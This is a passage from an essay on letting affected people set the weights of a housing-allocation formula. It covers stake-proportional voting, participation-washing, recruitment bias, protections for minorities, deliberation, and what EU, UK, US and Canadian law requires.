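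If a housing office gives people influence in proportion to their stake, it matters less exactly where the office draws the line between affected and unaffected people. Angell and Huseby (2020) defend this approach in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* with an example of three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to one person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail if votes are equal, but if votes are proportional to stake, each person wins the vote that matters most to them.

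The example works neatly because the large stakes in it never conflict. On the housing list, shelter residents and long-waiting applicants both badly need the same flat, so the principle can limit the neighbours' influence but can't resolve the conflict between groups A and B. Stakes are also hard to measure. Homeowners in group C might claim a large stake because they fear their property will lose value. Angell and Huseby reply that the strength of an interest need not match the money involved, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it.

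They reject two other ways of dividing influence. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would give everybody the same total voting power to spread over all the decisions that affect them. Suppose the three groups are equal in size and each person has 100 points to spend on council decisions. If people in groups A and B spend 90 each on housing and people in group C spend 20, the groups' shares are 45%, 45% and 10%. These are the shares used earlier for influence by stake, so Y wins without the office having to judge anybody's stake. But people who depend on the council for housing, care and schooling would have fewer points to spend on each.

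Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would also adjust votes according to how badly off people are. If the office moved ten percentage points of influence from group B to group A for this reason, X would beat Y by 60.1 to 57.4. Angell and Huseby accept that social justice is important but object to using it to determine voting weights.

The remaining argument is about publishing the weights. Philosophers who defend "public reason" hold that people may impose rules on one another only if they can justify them in terms that every reasonable person could accept. If the weights are published, an applicant can challenge them, for example by asking why need counts for 40% and not 50%. This is much harder with a computer model that has learned its priorities from past lettings. If landlords used to favour tenants of one religion, such a model might do the same without anyone noticing. This is a good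 argument for publishing weights, but it applies equally to weights that an official has chosen.

### What people don't get to choose

Critics of participation in AI argue that organisations often invite people to decide small questions after settling the large ones. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call the worst cases "participation-washing". They distinguish between unpaid or unnoticed work (such as labelling images to prove one is human), short consultations, and long partnerships that aim at justice. Asking people to declare weights on a form is at best a consultation, unless the office has committed to using them. Sloane and colleagues warn that when cities require participation workshops before granting permits, the workshops can become a performance that changes nothing.

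*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) gives an older example of this worry. In the 1920s, British colonial administrators ruled through local chiefs, which made their rule look participatory while they kept the power. The paper also argues that participation exercises run by private bodies can't replace democratic politics, in which decision-makers answer to citizens who hold rights. A private landlord therefore can't gain a council's legitimacy by collecting weights from its tenants.

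The objection fits the housing list well, since leaving out local ties, or rating every wait of more than two years at 100, changed the winner without changing what anyone wanted. A few such choices can produce thousands of possible models. *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input* (Simson, Draxler and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that predicts who has public health coverage in the US. Four design decisions, including which features to leave out and how to process income data, produced 16,352 possible models. The paper also cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects, only 10% of which involved stakeholders in tasks such as choosing models or features.

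But the researchers in the same study put these design choices to the public on a citizen science website, explained them in plain language, and found that participants' choices could be better than common professional practice. They also used the answers to discard options that a wide majority found unacceptable. The participants came from around the world and most had no stake in American health coverage, so although the study tests whether lay people can make such choices, it doesn't test whether the right people made them.

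A housing office could also ask people about the criteria and rating scales, and include "no formula" among the options. If a law or missing records prevent it from offering some of these choices, it should publish what it fixed beforehand and why. Letting people set the weights is worthwhile even if others control the other decisions, provided the office doesn't claim that people consented to choices it never offered them.

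### Who should take part?

The people with the most at stake often don't take part. Birhane and colleagues observe that an open invitation tends to miss the worst-off, including people who can't read well, have no spare time or don't know anyone who would tell them about it. Kidney patients made up only a tenth of the participants in the US transplant exercise, and nobody who ate the donated food in Pittsburgh helped design the formula.

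How participants are recruited can decide who gets the flat. Suppose again that group A has 300 shelter residents, group B has 100 long-waiting applicants and group C has 100 neighbours, and that everyone declares their group's weights. If 10% of A, 40% of B and 60% of C volunteer, the groups supply 30, 40 and 60 people.

| Who declares weights | People from A, B and C | Need, waiting, ties | First |
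|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 300, 100, 100 | 52, 30, 18 | X |
| Volunteers | 30, 40, 60 | 36.2, 35.4, 28.5 | Z |
| A typical random draw of 50 | 30, 10, 10 | 52, 30, 18 | X |
| One representative per group | 1, 1, 1 | 40, 36.7, 23.3 | Z |

The office could correct for uneven turnout by counting each group's volunteers in proportion to the group's real size, which would give the flat back to X. This correction fails if the shelter residents who volunteer want different things from those who don't, which could happen if the most desperate residents are the least likely to fill in a form.

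Random selection avoids this problem if the people selected agree to take part, so the office would have to pay them and offer help with childcare, travel and reading. In this example, a random group of 50 would choose a different winner than the whole population would about 4% of the time. The office could remove most of that risk by drawing a fixed number of people from each group.

Representatives have more time to learn what the rating scales mean, and they can bargain. They can also speak for children and for people too ill to attend. But a shelter manager may not hold the residents' views, and giving equal seats to groups of different sizes changes the result. For a housing list, it is probably best to pay people drawn at random from each group to take part, and to use representatives only for those who can't speak for themselves.

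None of these methods includes people who will apply three years from now, although the formula may decide their cases. They also have a claim under the all-affected principle, which is a reason to repeat the exercise regularly.

### Limits on what a majority can decide

Even if everyone takes part, a majority can give almost no weight to a criterion that matters only to a few people. Suppose the office adds a fourth criterion, the need for a step-free flat. Of every 100 people, 95 give it no weight and give 40 to general need, 37 to waiting time and 23 to local ties. The other five are disabled and give 80 to step-free access and 10 each to general need and waiting time. The new criterion's average weight is 4%, so even the highest rating on it adds only four points. A wheelchair user rated 40, 40 and 20 on the original criteria would score 38 and lose to Z, who would score 57, even if the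 flat were the only step-free one in the area and Z could manage stairs.

A majority can also harm a minority through a criterion that looks neutral. If most families in a neighbourhood have lived there for generations, a heavy weight on local ties will keep out recent immigrants even though the formula doesn't include place of birth.

Supporters of wider participation accept that some things should not be put to a vote. Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that an ideal world would need no limits on who may vote, but would still need limits on what they may vote about. Angell and Huseby combine autonomy with the principle of equal moral worth, which forbids sacrificing some people's vital interests to benefit others except in extreme cases.

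The office could set a minimum weight to help the wheelchair user get the step-free flat, but the minimum would have to exceed 19% and would distort the ranking for every ordinary flat. A simpler safeguard is to offer step-free flats first to people who need them and use the formula only to choose among those applicants. English law has a looser protection of this kind. The Housing Act 1996 requires a council's allocation scheme to give "reasonable preference" to certain groups, including homeless people and those in overcrowded housing, even if they are unpopular locally.

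An official who could add these limits freely could control the result as surely as one who set the weights. The limits should therefore be few, and a legislature or court should set them instead of the office that runs the list. Stating them as results, such as "no wheelchair user loses a step-free flat to someone who can climb stairs", also helps people see whether the office has kept to them.

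### Adding up weights or giving reasons

An average reflects what people want, but it gives X no reason why waiting time should count nearly as much as need. On one view of democracy, a decision is justified only if people have exchanged reasons for it. People who fill in forms privately don't do this, and someone who declares 70 for waiting time out of spite counts as much as someone who has thought about it for a week. LaCroix similarly objects that training AI systems on average preferences can hide legitimate differences between groups. LaCroix points to alternatives such as "jury learning", which keeps different evaluators' judgements separate, and the "Habermas Machine", an AI system meant to approximate democratic deliberation.

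The natural remedy is for people to talk before they declare their weights. Discussion can correct mistakes, such as those of the kidney participants who misread a comparison, and people may learn that a criterion they had ignored matters a great deal to someone else. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* adds that people learn to give reasons and hear objections by practising, so a scheme in which they never have to give reasons may leave them less able to govern themselves. But confident speakers can dominate a discussion, so it makes sense for people to declare their weights in private.

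Cost is a serious obstacle. According to Fulay and colleagues, a citizens' assembly can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and in-person deliberation often has room for only 100 to 200 people. In their own system, an AI interviewer talked to each person for 45 minutes and completed more than 90 interviews in two days. Other participants could then hear excerpts through a display. Using it increased trust and understanding, but it did not consistently make people more curious about one another or more willing to engage, and it sometimes drew attention to their divisions.

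In that system, a language model also predicted how strongly each person would support a proposal. A housing office should not replace the weights people state with predictions, since people can state three weights themselves. It could use recorded interviews to share people's reasons, then ask everyone for their weights.

Groups A and B may still disagree after hearing each other out, and the office will have to use some set of weights. It can then tell the losing side that their view counted as much as anyone else's. That is a reason for them to accept the weights, though it doesn't show that the weights are right. The reason is stronger if the losing side had a real chance to persuade the others.

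### What the law requires

No general rule on automated decisions in the European Union, the UK, the US or Canada appears to give affected people a say in a formula's weights. The rules mostly give them rights to be notified, to get an explanation and to appeal.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent to make such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Organisations must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved. The GDPR comes closest to giving people a say before any decision is made. An organisation that has to assess the risks of handling personal data must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate", but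 it doesn't have to follow them.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services. The European Parliament adopted changes to the Act in June 2026. The duties for this category, such as risk management and human oversight, now apply from 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). A duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives 2028 as the expected date for the Act to take full effect. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes only bought time.

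The Act may not cover a formula with declared weights. Its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, and a sum of three ratings with weights from a public vote seems to fit that description. A formula that had learned its weights from past lettings probably would not fit it. An office could therefore have fewer duties under the Act when people set the weights directly.

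In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions, but organisations must still tell people about significant decisions of this kind and let them make representations, get human intervention and contest the result. The Housing Act 1996 requires English councils to consult certain housing associations before a major change to their allocation schemes. The duty doesn't cover applicants, but councils must take reasonable steps to inform people the change is likely to affect.

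The US has no general federal law on automated decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must give the specific reasons for refusing someone credit. Public housing agencies may choose which applicants get preference, but federal rules require them to consider public comments on their plans. People can therefore argue about priorities before an agency applies them, but have no power to set them.

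Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to assess a system's impact, give notice, explain decisions and offer a way to challenge them. Quebec goes further on explanation, letting people ask for the main factors and parameters behind a decision that a public body made about them entirely by computer. They can also present observations to a member of staff. X could probably use the right to an explanation to learn how much weight the formula gave to need, but not to change that weight.

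An office that wants affected people to set the weights will generally have to give them that power voluntarily, and it will remain legally responsible for the result. If the average weights discriminated unlawfully against disabled applicants, the office could not defend itself by saying that the public had chosen the weights.
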